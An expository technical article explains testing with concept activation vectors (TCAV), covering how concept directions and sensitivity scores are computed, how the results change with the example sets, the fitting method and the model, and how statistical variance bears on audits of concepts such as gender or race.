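# Concept activation vectors: measuring what a model is sensitive to, and how the result changes with the examples and the model

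## What concept activation vectors measure

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that stands for a concept a person has chosen, such as "striped", "female" or "toxic". An analyst collects examples of the concept, runs them through the network and works out which way its internal numbers shift when the concept is present. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) then measures whether a shift in that direction would raise or lower a given output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced both in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, mainly for image classifiers. Researchers are still revising the method. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) propose a unified framework for it in *α-TCAV*.

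### Layers, scores and directions

A network that sorts animal photos into classes such as "zebra" processes each photo in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before, using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list of numbers. The list that one layer produces for one photo is the photo's activation at that layer. In DenseNet-121, an image network that Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examine in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, the next-to-last layer produces 1,024 numbers. If a layer produced only two, we could plot each photo as a dot on a sheet of paper.

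The last layer turns the activation into one raw score per class, called a logit. The higher the zebra logit is compared with the others, the more likely the model is to answer "zebra". Moving the dot slightly changes the zebra logit. The gradient is an arrow from the dot in the direction in which this logit rises fastest, and the arrow's length is the rate of that rise.

A linear classifier separates two groups of dots with a straight line (in a real layer, with a flat boundary in many dimensions). To find the CAV for "striped", we could run fifty photos of striped things and fifty random photos through the network and find the line that best separates the two groups. The CAV is the arrow at right angles to that line, pointing towards the striped side. The random photos are the comparison examples, and both sets, with their labels, make up the concept dataset.

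*Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter by Li, explains how to compare the two arrows using the angle between them. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a small step along the CAV raises the zebra logit, and if it is above 90 degrees, the step lowers it. The step changes the layer's activations, so nobody has to add stripes to a picture. The conceptual sensitivity for the photo is the rate at which the logit rises or falls along the CAV. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos with a positive sensitivity. A score of 0.8 means that a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 80% of them.

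### Why concepts, and why examples

Kim and colleagues developed the method because the explanations in wide use at the time described a model's output in terms of pixels. The best-known kind, the saliency map, shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel of a picture. Each map covers only one picture, so a person who wants to know what matters for a whole class has to inspect many maps and form an impression. The person also can't choose which concept to test. A bright patch over a face doesn't show whether the output responds to gender, age, skin tone or the edge of a hat, because no single pixel represents a concept such as "female".

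Their evidence that this matters in practice comes from a small trial in which fifty online workers looked at saliency maps for networks trained on photos with a caption written into the image. The workers rated how much the picture and the caption each mattered to the network. They were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were highly confident about as often when wrong as when right. Because the trial covered only two types of saliency map and one artificial task, it gives more reason to distrust people's reading of those maps than to distrust pixel-level methods in general.

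The analyst specifies a concept by collecting examples of it, because a rule is rarely available. Nobody can write down "female" or even "striped" as a formula over pixels. The concept need not be among the classes or labels on which the network was trained. For one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. Defining a concept by its examples has an old precedent. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the classical definition of a concept as a set of objects.

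A CAV represents whatever separates the two sets of examples, which may not be what the analyst had in mind. If most of the "female" photos show indoor scenes and the comparison photos do not, the vector will partly represent "indoors". Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" vector. The top three were pinstripes, probably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photos. Abstract concepts are harder to capture. Li cites "happiness", which needs many more examples than a texture does. The vector can also depend on who assigns the labels. In the chest X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues studied, the race labels record how patients identified themselves, and labels assigned by a clinician could yield a different vector under the same name.

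### Encoded and used

A layer encodes a concept if a classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations. The model uses the concept if the concept affects its output. A model can encode a concept without using it, though readers of CAV results often confuse the two.

As Glocker and colleagues describe it, a network's last layer assigns a weight to each number in the layer before and adds up the results. That earlier layer can contain information in a form that does not affect these sums. A separate classifier, trained on the same numbers to detect the concept, learns its own weights and may find the information easily. Researchers call such a classifier a probe, and the linear classifier behind a CAV is one. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the main limitation of probing to this separate training. Because researchers train the probe after the model,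 its accuracy is evidence about the information in the activations, not about the model's predictions.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested the point directly in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help with the task. A probe still distinguished past from present with about 83% accuracy in one type of model, compared with 50% for guessing. It did no better on the same type of model trained on an equal number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When the models started with random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

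*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the next-to-last layer of disease models carries substantial information about age, race and sex, across several kinds of medical image. Glocker and colleagues tested whether this means the diagnoses depend on race. They froze a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained only a new last layer to predict the patient's race. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance.

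| Network that supplied the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on chest X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had no medical images in its training data, so it could not have learned about race in X-rays. Its features still predicted race about as well as the disease model's did. A model can use a concept only if a probe can find it in the model's features, but on this evidence a successful probe is far from enough to show that the model uses it. Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease model used race, but some statistical tests linked race to its outputs, and they warn that their visual checks could miss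 weak connections.

Even the "necessary" half holds only if the probe is good enough and is applied in the right place. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a vision model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, the parts of the activation that belong to the objects influenced the answer, although a linear probe could recover the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count well from those parts, but replacing them had little effect on the answer.

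TCAV combines a probe's direction with the gradient of the output. Unlike probe accuracy, a positive conceptual sensitivity is therefore evidence about how the output responds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) suggests that adding the gradient is useful. The study took a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model, and broke the activations down into many small features. It ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by the gradient of the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer for 13 to 27% of statements. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on probe alignment flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%. This is one preprint, mainly about one probe in one model, and it did not test TCAV itself.

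The gradient does not establish that the model uses the concept, however. It describes the response to a very small step along the vector, and the vector may be the wrong one. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports that probes fitted by ordinary least squares read a quantity correctly from a toy language model, but interventions along their directions failed. Probes fitted with a penalty on large weights came close to the directions that did work, so the fitting method can determine whether a vector matches a direction the model uses. A vector can also represent a second concept along with the intended one. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) calls this entanglement and shows that it can make TCAV results misleading. A stronger test of whether the model uses a concept is to change or remove the information inside the network and observe the output.

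### Governance-relevant concepts

A governance-relevant concept is one that an auditor or regulator has reason to ask about, such as gender or ethnicity. The Alan Turing Institute's *Concept Activation Vectors*, a short guide to the technique, gives gender-associated names and employment gaps as concepts to test in a model that screens job applications. Its medical example is the type of scanner used for a chest X-ray, a confounder that goes along with a disease in the data without being a sign of it. The model should respond to features of a tumour instead. Auditors and regulators also have reason to ask about a speaker's accent in a speech recognition system and toxicity in a system that moderates comments.

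Whether a concept counts as sensitive depends on the application and on who might be harmed. The computation is the same for "female" as for "striped", and nothing in the activations marks either concept as sensitive. For example, camera type matters little in an app that sorts holiday photos, but scanner type can affect whether a model trained at one hospital works on patients at another.

The label also does not imply that the model should ignore the concept. A toxicity filter has to respond to toxicity, and age has a real statistical connection with disease. Glocker and colleagues point to fairness research in which a model needs information about group membership to treat groups fairly. A TCAV score can inform, but not replace, a judgement about whether the use of a concept is acceptable.

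### Three causes of a changed result

Suppose an auditor tests a hiring model for the concept "female" and gets a TCAV score of 0.8 in spring and 0.6 in autumn. Belinkov's account of probing helps list the possible causes. A probe's measured performance depends on the probe, the dataset used to train and evaluate it, and the model and its training data. If the auditor keeps the layer and the type of classifier the same, three possible causes remain.

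The vector and score depend partly on chance, because the comparison examples are usually drawn at random. Another draw gives a somewhat different vector and score, even with the same concept examples and model. Random images used in place of the concept examples will also produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, and keep only results that consistently differ from a score of 0.5.

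The second is a change in the concept examples. The auditor may have collected new ones or corrected labels, or the old examples may no longer stand for the same thing, as when a harmless word becomes a slur. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice of examples can affect the vector. For each of 32 concepts, it computed one vector from each of two image collections, using the same unchanged model. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. The study compared two separate collections, not one collection as it changed over time, but an auditor who replaces old examples with new ones makes the same kind of swap.

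"Concept dataset drift" is a convenient name for this second cause when it happens over time, though it does not appear to be an established term. Ramaswamy and colleagues write about the choice of "probe dataset", and Li uses "concept dataset" for the concept examples but not the comparison examples. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the similar phrase "concept drift" for a change over time in the joint distribution of a model's inputs and the labels it should predict, which other authors call dataset shift or concept shift. *ConceptDrift* is also the name of a method for finding biases in the weights of a probe.

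The third cause is a change in the model. Retraining or fine-tuning (further training on new data) can change the activations the model produces for the same inputs, which is called representation drift. It can also change how later layers respond to those activations. *Analyzing Finetuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) compares models that handle both text and images before and after fine-tuning, and finds that their internal concepts changed.

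Only the third cause is a change in the model itself, and the auditor cannot identify it from the two scores alone. Repeated runs on each date show how much of the gap chance could explain. To separate the other two causes, the auditor must still have either the spring examples or the spring model. Running the spring examples through the autumn model, or the autumn examples through the spring model, gives a third score that differs from one of the original scores only in the examples and from the other only in the model.

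## How the vector and the sensitivity score are computed

A TCAV run needs a trained model, a layer and three sets of inputs: concept examples, comparison examples and inputs of the class under test. The concept and comparison examples determine the vector. The analyst uses the class inputs only at the end, to count how many have a positive conceptual sensitivity. The method only reads activations and gradients from the model, so the analyst doesn't retrain or modify it.

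### The procedure, step by step

The analyst first collects examples. To test "striped" for the class "zebra", Li uses 50 concept images and ten comparison sets of 50 random images each. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) recommend at least 60 examples per concept. They varied the numbers of concept and random images for three image networks, and with more than 60 examples the vectors separated the two kinds of image with high accuracy. They measured only accuracy, so their test does not show that 60 examples give a stable TCAV score. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide from Google's PAIR research group, warns that a set with too few examples may capture more concepts than the analyst intends, or different ones.

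The analyst then picks a layer and records the activation of every example there. The activation for an input x, written f(x), is a list of m numbers. Image networks often arrange a layer's numbers in a grid with a width, a height and several channels. The analyst flattens this grid into one list, so m is width × height × channels. Schmalwasser and colleagues give m as 100,352 for a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image network, and about a million for EVA-02-L/14, a more recent one.

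A linear classifier now separates the two sets of activations. For an activation a, it computes w · a + b, where w is a list of m weights, b is a constant, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. If w · a + b is positive, the classifier assigns the activation to the concept, and if it is negative, to the comparison set. The boundary consists of the points where w · a + b is zero. As a vector, w is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept side, so it is the concept activation vector (CAV). Dividing w by its length gives a vector v of length 1.

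Before using v, the analyst should test the classifier on examples it was not trained on. In a layer with 100,000 numbers, some flat boundary will almost always separate 120 training examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. Kim and colleagues used a held-out set one third the size of the training set. If accuracy on that set is close to guessing, the vector does not represent anything the concept examples have in common.

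The part of the network after the chosen layer is a function h, which turns an activation into the logit of the class. The conceptual sensitivity for one input x is the directional derivative of h along v:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

In the expression with the limit, we add a tiny multiple ε of the vector v to the activation, see how much the logit changes, and divide by ε. The expression on the right gives the same number without taking this step. The gradient ∇h lists how fast the logit rises with each of the m numbers in the activation, and its dot product with v gives the rate of change along v.

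The last step is to count:

TCAV score = (number of class inputs with S(x) > 0) / (number of class inputs)

An input with zero sensitivity counts the same as one with negative sensitivity. As Schnoor and colleagues point out, a score of 0 can therefore mean that the concept lowers the logit for every input or has no effect on any of them.

Studies compute the sensitivity score over different sets of inputs. Kim and colleagues use every input with the class label. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) defines the score over inputs that contain the concept. For the class "apron" and the concept "female", the first method would count over photos of aprons and the second over photos of women, so scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

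In the code that Kim and colleagues published, the user sets the target class, the concepts, the layers and the number of times to repeat the process with new comparison examples.

### A worked example with two neurons

In a layer with two neurons, each activation is a pair (a1, a2), so we can do the whole calculation by hand. Suppose three concept examples produce the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three comparison examples, called set A, produce (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0).

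The simplest way to get a vector is to subtract the average comparison activation from the average concept activation. The concept average is (4, 1) and the comparison average is (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). Scaling this to length 1 gives v = (1, 0). On average, the concept examples have a higher value than set A on neuron 1 and the same value on neuron 2.

Suppose also that the rest of the network computes the logit h = a1·a2 − a1. The logit changes at the rate a2 − 1 as a1 rises and at the rate a1 as a2 rises, so its gradient is (a2 − 1, a1). The table shows the result for four inputs of the class, and the result with a different comparison set, B.

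| Class input | Gradient | S with set A, v = (1, 0) | S with set B, v = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| (−3, 0.5) | (−0.5, −3) | −0.5 | −3 |
| (−2, 4) | (3, −2) | 3 | −2 |
| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With set A, three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.75. Set B produces the activations (3, −3), (4, −2) and (5, −4), which average (4, −3). The concept examples have the same average on neuron 1, so the two averages differ only on neuron 2, and the difference is (0, 4). The vector becomes (0, 1) and the score falls to 0.25. The model, layer, class inputs and concept examples are unchanged.

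The same thing can happen with real data, because the instruction to collect comparison examples allows many different choices. Kim and colleagues write in the notes to their code that learning a gender concept takes examples of "female" and examples of something not female, which could be photos of landscapes or photos of men. Landscapes would probably give a vector that mostly represents the presence of a person, while photos of men would give one closer to gender. An auditor who kept the concept examples but not the comparison examples could mistake a drop in the score from 0.75 to 0.25 for a change in the model.

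The product a1·a2 in the formula for h makes the gradient vary between inputs. If h were a weighted sum of a1 and a2, the gradient would be the same for every input, so all the sensitivities would be equal and the score could only be 0 or 1. This happens in many real networks at the last layer before the logits, because each logit is a weighted sum of that layer's numbers. A score of 1 at that layer does not show that the evidence is stronger there.

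### Ways of fitting the vector

The original method, from Kim and colleagues, trains a linear classifier instead of subtracting averages. Of the several types of classifier available, the most common choice, according to Pahde and colleagues, is a support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary so that the gap between the two sets is as wide as possible. The examples closest to the gap determine where the boundary lies. Logistic regression models the probability that an activation belongs to the concept and picks the weights that make the actual labels most probable. Ridge and lasso regression treat the labels as the numbers +1 and −1 and minimise the squared error, with a penalty on large weights. The lasso penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the resulting vector involves fewer neurons.

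These methods can give quite different vectors from the same examples. With set A, an SVM that puts every example on the correct side gives v = (0.71, 0.71), 45 degrees from the difference of averages. The SVM gives neuron 2 as much weight as neuron 1, even though the concept examples and set A have the same average on neuron 2.

The reason is the variation within each set. In set A, neuron 2 is low whenever neuron 1 is high, and the concept examples show a weaker version of the same pattern. Adding the two neurons' values cancels much of this variation, giving sums of 2, 2 and 2 for set A and 4, 6 and 5 for the concept examples. The gap between the sets is 1.41 along the diagonal, compared with 1 along neuron 1 alone. The diagonal is therefore the better direction for separating the sets, but it is not the direction in which the concept examples differ from set A on average.

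Pahde and colleagues call anything in the activations that is unrelated to the concept label a "distractor", including noise and other concepts. They show mathematically, for two neurons with normally distributed noise, that a distractor can tilt the weights of logistic regression and of an SVM away from the concept's own direction. The tilt helps the classifier because it reduces the spread within each set.

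Their alternative, PatternCAV, turns the regression around. A classifier predicts the label from the activations. PatternCAV predicts each neuron's activation from the label, one neuron at a time, and collects the slopes into a vector. Pahde and colleagues prove that with two labels this vector is the difference of averages used in the worked example:

v ∝ mean(concept activations) − mean(comparison activations)

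Distractors that vary independently of the label average out as the number of examples grows. In tests where the researchers knew the true direction, PatternCAVs came closer to it than SVM vectors did.

PatternCAV also handles neurons with different ranges better. If all values of neuron 1 become ten times as large, so does the difference of averages for that neuron. Logistic regression without a penalty instead divides the weight on neuron 1 by ten, because this keeps its predictions the same. If both methods started with the vector (1, 1), PatternCAV would now give (10, 1) and logistic regression (0.1, 1).

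This can affect the TCAV score. Suppose the later layers compensate for the larger values, so the network's outputs stay the same. The gradient for neuron 1 then falls to a tenth of what it was. With PatternCAV, neuron 1's contribution to the sensitivity does not change, because 10 × 0.1 = 1. With logistic regression, that contribution falls to a hundredth of what it was. Two networks with identical outputs could therefore get different scores from the same examples, which is a problem for anyone comparing a model with a retrained version. Rescaling the activations before fitting can help, but Pahde and colleagues note that analysts commonly skip this step.

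PatternCAV does not remove everything unrelated to the concept. The proof assumes that the distractor is independent of the label, so a difference between the two sets, such as indoor scenes in the "female" photos, still enters the vector. Pahde and colleagues recommend considering a classifier's weights instead when the task is to detect whether an input contains the concept, since the weights separate the two sets more accurately.

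FastCAV, the method that Schmalwasser and colleagues propose, also works with averages. It subtracts the average of all examples, concept and comparison together, from the average of the concept examples. With set A, the overall average is (2.5, 1), and the result is (4, 1) − (2.5, 1) = (1.5, 0). This has the same direction as (3, 0), and a little algebra shows that it always will. For p concept examples and q comparison examples:

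mean(concept) − mean(all) = q / (p + q) × [mean(concept) − mean(comparison)]

The FastCAV and PatternCAV vectors differ only in length. The TCAV score depends only on a vector's direction, so both methods give the same score on the same examples.

Pahde and colleagues nevertheless emphasise how much the method differs from an SVM, while Schmalwasser and colleagues emphasise the similarity and prove that the two directions agree under assumptions they call strong. The activations in each set must follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, the sets must be equally large, and nearly every example must help determine the SVM's boundary. The last condition is realistic when a layer has far more numbers than there are examples. The condition on spread fails in the two-neuron example because the neurons vary together.

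Their measurements on real networks fall between the two positions. For seven image models, the average cosine similarity between FastCAV and SVM vectors ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, which corresponds to angles of about 26 to 36 degrees. Two unrelated directions in such large layers would be almost at right angles, so the methods agree substantially. But the remaining angle can change the sign of individual sensitivities. With set A, the SVM vector happens to give the same score as the difference of averages, 0.75. If we add a fifth class input at (−2, 2), with gradient (1, −2), its sensitivity is 1 along the difference of averages, (1, 0), but −0.71 along the SVM vector, (0.71, 0.71), so the scores become 0.8 and 0.6.

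The broad conclusions of an analysis may hold despite such differences. Schmalwasser and colleagues repeated one type of experiment from the original TCAV paper with both methods, using GoogLeNet, an older image network. For the class "ladybug", both methods gave higher scores to "polka-dotted" and "striped" than to "zigzagged", especially in later layers. But this agreement is only in how the concepts rank, so an auditor who compares scores from two dates needs to use the same fitting method for both.

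The practical reason to use FastCAV is its speed, which was on average 46 times that of an SVM. For ResNet50, one vector took about 1.1 seconds instead of 135, so 500 repeats for one concept in one layer would take about nine minutes instead of nearly 19 hours.

### Relative CAVs

An analyst can also use examples of a second concept as the comparison set, which produces what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV. They introduced it because related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have vectors that point in similar directions when each is compared with random images. Training a classifier to separate brown hair from black hair removes from the vector much of what the two have in common. For textures, Kim and colleagues compared each concept with several others at once, for example "striped" with a set that combined "dotted" and "meshed".

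Whether an audit should use an ordinary or a relative CAV depends on what it is testing. To test for gender, a relative CAV that compares "female" photos with "male" photos is better than an ordinary CAV that compares them with random photos, if the "female" and "male" sets are similar in other respects.

A relative score is easy to misread, because it describes a contrast between two concepts. With the difference of averages, we can see this directly. If R is a set of random examples, then

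mean(striped) − mean(dotted) = [mean(striped) − mean(R)] − [mean(dotted) − mean(R)]

Before any scaling to length 1, the relative sensitivity is therefore the sensitivity to "striped" minus the sensitivity to "dotted". If these are −1 and −3 for some input, both concepts lower the logit, but the relative sensitivity is −1 − (−3) = 2. The relative score for "striped" against "dotted" can therefore be 1 even if stripes count against the class in the model.

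Swapping the two concepts reverses the vector, so their scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. In the sample output in *Concept-based Interpretability*, the documentation for Captum, a software library for PyTorch models, one pair of concepts has scores of 0.58 and 0.42. Both scores describe the same measurement, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. The library uses the same procedure when one member of the pair is a random set, and the random set's score then describes movement away from the concept.

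### What a score of 0.75 means, and scores that use magnitude

A score of 0.75 means that the sensitivity is positive for 75% of the class inputs. It does not mean that the concept accounts for 75% of the model's decision, and it does not measure how large the sensitivities are. In the worked example with set A, the sensitivities were 2, 1, −0.5 and 3. The score would still be 0.75 if all four were a thousand times smaller, or if the −0.5 were −100, which would make the average sensitivity strongly negative.

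Schnoor and colleagues interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence, scores near 0.5 as neutral and scores near 0 as mostly negative. A score of 0.25 is therefore as far from neutral as a score of 0.75, in the opposite direction. A concept that strongly raises the logit for half the inputs and strongly lowers it for the other half also scores 0.5, so a neutral score does not mean the concept has no effect.

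The score also measures the change in only one class's logit. If a step along "striped" raises the zebra logit by 2 and the horse logit by 3, the sensitivity for "zebra" is positive, but the probability of "zebra" falls relative to that of "horse".

Kim and colleagues noted in the original paper that one could use the size of the sensitivities as well as their sign, and later researchers have done this in several ways. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, needed such a measure for classifiers that detect abusive language. Negative emotion words are a useful sign of abuse, but a sentence that describes a group as oppressed contains one without being abusive. The share of positive sensitivities can show that a classifier associates negative emotion with abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues also wanted to know whether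 the influence was strong enough to make the classifier ignore the context, so they added a second score:

TCAV_mag = (sum of the positive sensitivities) / (number of inputs)

With set A, this is (2 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5. Negative sensitivities add nothing to the sum, so changing −0.5 to −100 doesn't affect this score either. TCAV_mag has no upper limit, and it depends on the scale of the logits. If a model's logits all become ten times as large, TCAV_mag does too, even though the model ranks the classes as before. Nejadgholi and colleagues caution that the absolute values may not be definitive, and they use the score to compare classifiers. Differences in the range of the classifiers' logits can still distort this comparison.

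Captum avoids the problem of scale by dividing by the total size of all the sensitivities:

magnitude score = (sum of the positive sensitivities) / (sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities)

With set A, the magnitude score is 6 / 6.5 = 0.92. This score lies between 0 and 1, and a large negative sensitivity lowers it. The library reports it next to the ordinary score, and the two can move in opposite directions. In the library's sample output, for example, the ordinary score rises from 0.62 to 0.64 between two layers, while the magnitude score falls from 0.68 to 0.66. Since both scores have the same range, a report that gives "a TCAV score of 0.66" should state which one was used.

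Schnoor and colleagues are concerned with what happens close to zero. With set B, an SVM gives the vector (0.45, 0.89), and the sensitivity for the class input (−1, 3) is exactly zero. The score is 0.25. The slightest turn of the vector towards neuron 1 makes that sensitivity positive, and the score jumps to 0.5. Their α-TCAV replaces the count with a smooth curve:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α · S(x)) over the class inputs

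Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A large positive sensitivity counts as almost 1, a large negative one as almost 0, and one near zero as about 0.5. The number α sets how steep the curve is. When α is very large, the result is the ordinary TCAV score, and when α is close to zero, every concept scores about 0.5.

The table gives all four scores for the worked example, using the difference of averages. The last column shows the scores for set A if the logits become ten times as large.

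| Score | Set A | Set B | Set A, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| TCAV_mag | 1.5 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Captum magnitude score | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| α-TCAV with α = 1 | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

All four scores fall when set B replaces set A, so even the scores that use magnitude depend on the comparison examples. The last row also shows that the effect of a fixed α depends on the scale of the logits. Schnoor and colleagues therefore base α on how much each sensitivity varies from one draw of examples to the next.

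## Statistical theory: how far the score varies by chance

In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) give what they call the first theoretical analysis of how much a CAV varies with the random draw of comparison examples. They find that the CAV settles at a predictable rate as the number of comparison examples grows, but the score may not.

### How fast the vector settles

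Wenkmann and Garreau keep the concept examples fixed and increase N, the number of comparison examples. To measure how much the vector varies, they compute the variance of each of its m numbers across draws of the comparison examples and add up the variances. The total is zero only if every draw gives the same vector.

For the difference of averages, the proof is short. The concept average never changes, so all the variation comes from the comparison average, and an average of N independent draws has 1/N of the variance of a single draw:

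variance of the vector = (variance of one comparison activation) / N

Using ten times as many comparison examples therefore cuts the variance to a tenth. The standard deviation falls only as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

Logistic regression has no such formula for its weights, so its result holds only in the limit of large N. If w_N is the vector from N comparison examples and w_∞ is the vector it approaches, then √N · (w_N − w_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed spread. The gap between the two vectors therefore shrinks like 1/√N and, under one more technical condition, the variance falls like 1/N.

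The proof needs four assumptions:

- The comparison activations lie on all sides of the average concept activation.
- Extreme activations are rare.
- The classifier's constant b falls in step with the shrinking share of concept examples, so that N · e^b approaches a fixed number.
- The vector converges to a fixed limit as N grows.

The theorem relies heavily on the last assumption, that the vector converges, and shows how fast it does so. Wenkmann and Garreau also derive a 1/N result for SVMs.

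They tested the rate on four kinds of data. For images, they used networks such as ResNet50 and the concepts "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted". For tabular data, they used a small network that predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000, with the concepts "male" and "female". For text, they used film reviews, two language models and sets of positive, negative and neutral adjectives. For images combined with text, they used the models CLIP and LLaVA-1.5. They varied N from 10 to 300, fitted 50 vectors at each value and repeated the experiment ten times.

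Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N on all four kinds of data, but the curves they fitted to their measurements are less uniform. Each curve has the form a/N + b, where b stays constant as N grows. The table gives values calculated from these curves for one layer of ResNet50 and one layer of BERT, a language model. For comparison, an exact 1/N rule would reduce the variance of the vector by a factor of 30 between N = 10 and N = 300.

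| Model | Fitting method | Fall in vector variance, N = 10 to 300 | Standard deviation of score, N = 10 | Standard deviation of score, N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Difference of averages | factor of 21 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ResNet50 | Logistic regression | factor of 7 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ResNet50 | SVM | factor of 1.6 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| BERT | Difference of averages | factor of 30 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
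| BERT | Logistic regression | factor of 5 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| BERT | SVM | factor of 2 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

Only the difference of averages comes close to the 1/N rate. With an SVM, the default in the original TCAV code, using 30 times as many comparison examples at most halves the variance. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies to large N, because a few hundred examples may be far too few for a layer with many thousands of numbers. But an analyst can't count on the 1/N rate with every fitting method. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of averages to anyone who needs a stable vector.

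The 1/N rate also depends on treating the concept examples as fixed. Schnoor and colleagues treat both sets as random draws. For the difference of averages with N comparison examples and n concept examples, this gives

variance of the vector = (variance of one comparison activation) / N + (variance of one concept activation) / n

If both sets have 50 examples and the same spread, the two terms are equal, so even unlimited comparison images would only halve the variance. The second term, which comes from the concept examples, also contributes when an auditor collects new concept examples for each audit.

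### Why the score can keep changing

The conceptual sensitivity of an input is the dot product of its gradient and the vector, so its variance falls at the same rate as the vector's as examples are added. The TCAV score, however, uses only the sign of each sensitivity. Suppose an input's sensitivity would be 0.01 with unlimited examples, but the measured value varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the measured sensitivity is positive in 54% of draws. With 100 times as many examples, the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the measured sensitivity is positive in 84% of draws.

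| True sensitivity | Positive at first (standard deviation 0.1) | With 100 times the examples (0.01) | With 10,000 times the examples (0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 54% | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the true sensitivity is zero, the sign remains a coin flip at any N.

All inputs in a run share one vector, so inputs with similar gradients flip together, and the score varies more than it would if each input flipped independently. With independent flips, a class of 1,000 neutral inputs would score within about 0.03 of 0.5 in most runs. In the last layer before the logits, every input has the same gradient, so all of them flip together. With a true sensitivity of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the score there would be 1 in 54% of runs and 0 in the other 46%.

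Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of the score often levels off while the variance of the vector keeps falling. They attribute this to "borderline points", inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero, but offer this as an intuition, not a full proof. Their fitted curves suggest that the method used to fit the vector also matters. In the BERT layer, both variances level off with logistic regression and with an SVM. With the difference of averages, both keep falling, and the score's standard deviation drops from 0.21 to 0.04. Part of the plateau in the score's variance may therefore come from vectors that have not settled.

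The auditor's score was 0.8 in spring and 0.6 in autumn. If each score comes from a single run with a standard deviation of 0.15, as with logistic regression in BERT, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a gap of 0.2 could easily be chance. If each score is an average over 30 independent runs, the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.04, and the random choice of comparison examples is unlikely to explain the gap.

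### Significance tests and their null hypotheses

Kim and colleagues apply a two-sided t-test to the scores from their repeated runs, typically 500, to check whether the average differs from 0.5:

t = (average score − 0.5) / (standard deviation of the scores / √number of runs)

The null hypothesis is that the scores average 0.5 over repeated draws of comparison examples. Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses. They use two, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but it failed the test. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

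With enough runs, even an average score close to the neutral value of 0.5 can differ from it significantly. For example, 500 runs with an average score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.15 give t ≈ 3.

Later studies instead compare the concept's scores with scores from random vectors, under the null hypothesis that the two have the same average. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), which tests concepts made of image patches, builds a control group by repeatedly running TCAV on two random sets. *Explaining Explainability* fits 30 vectors per concept and applies Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different spreads, with a significance threshold of 0.01.

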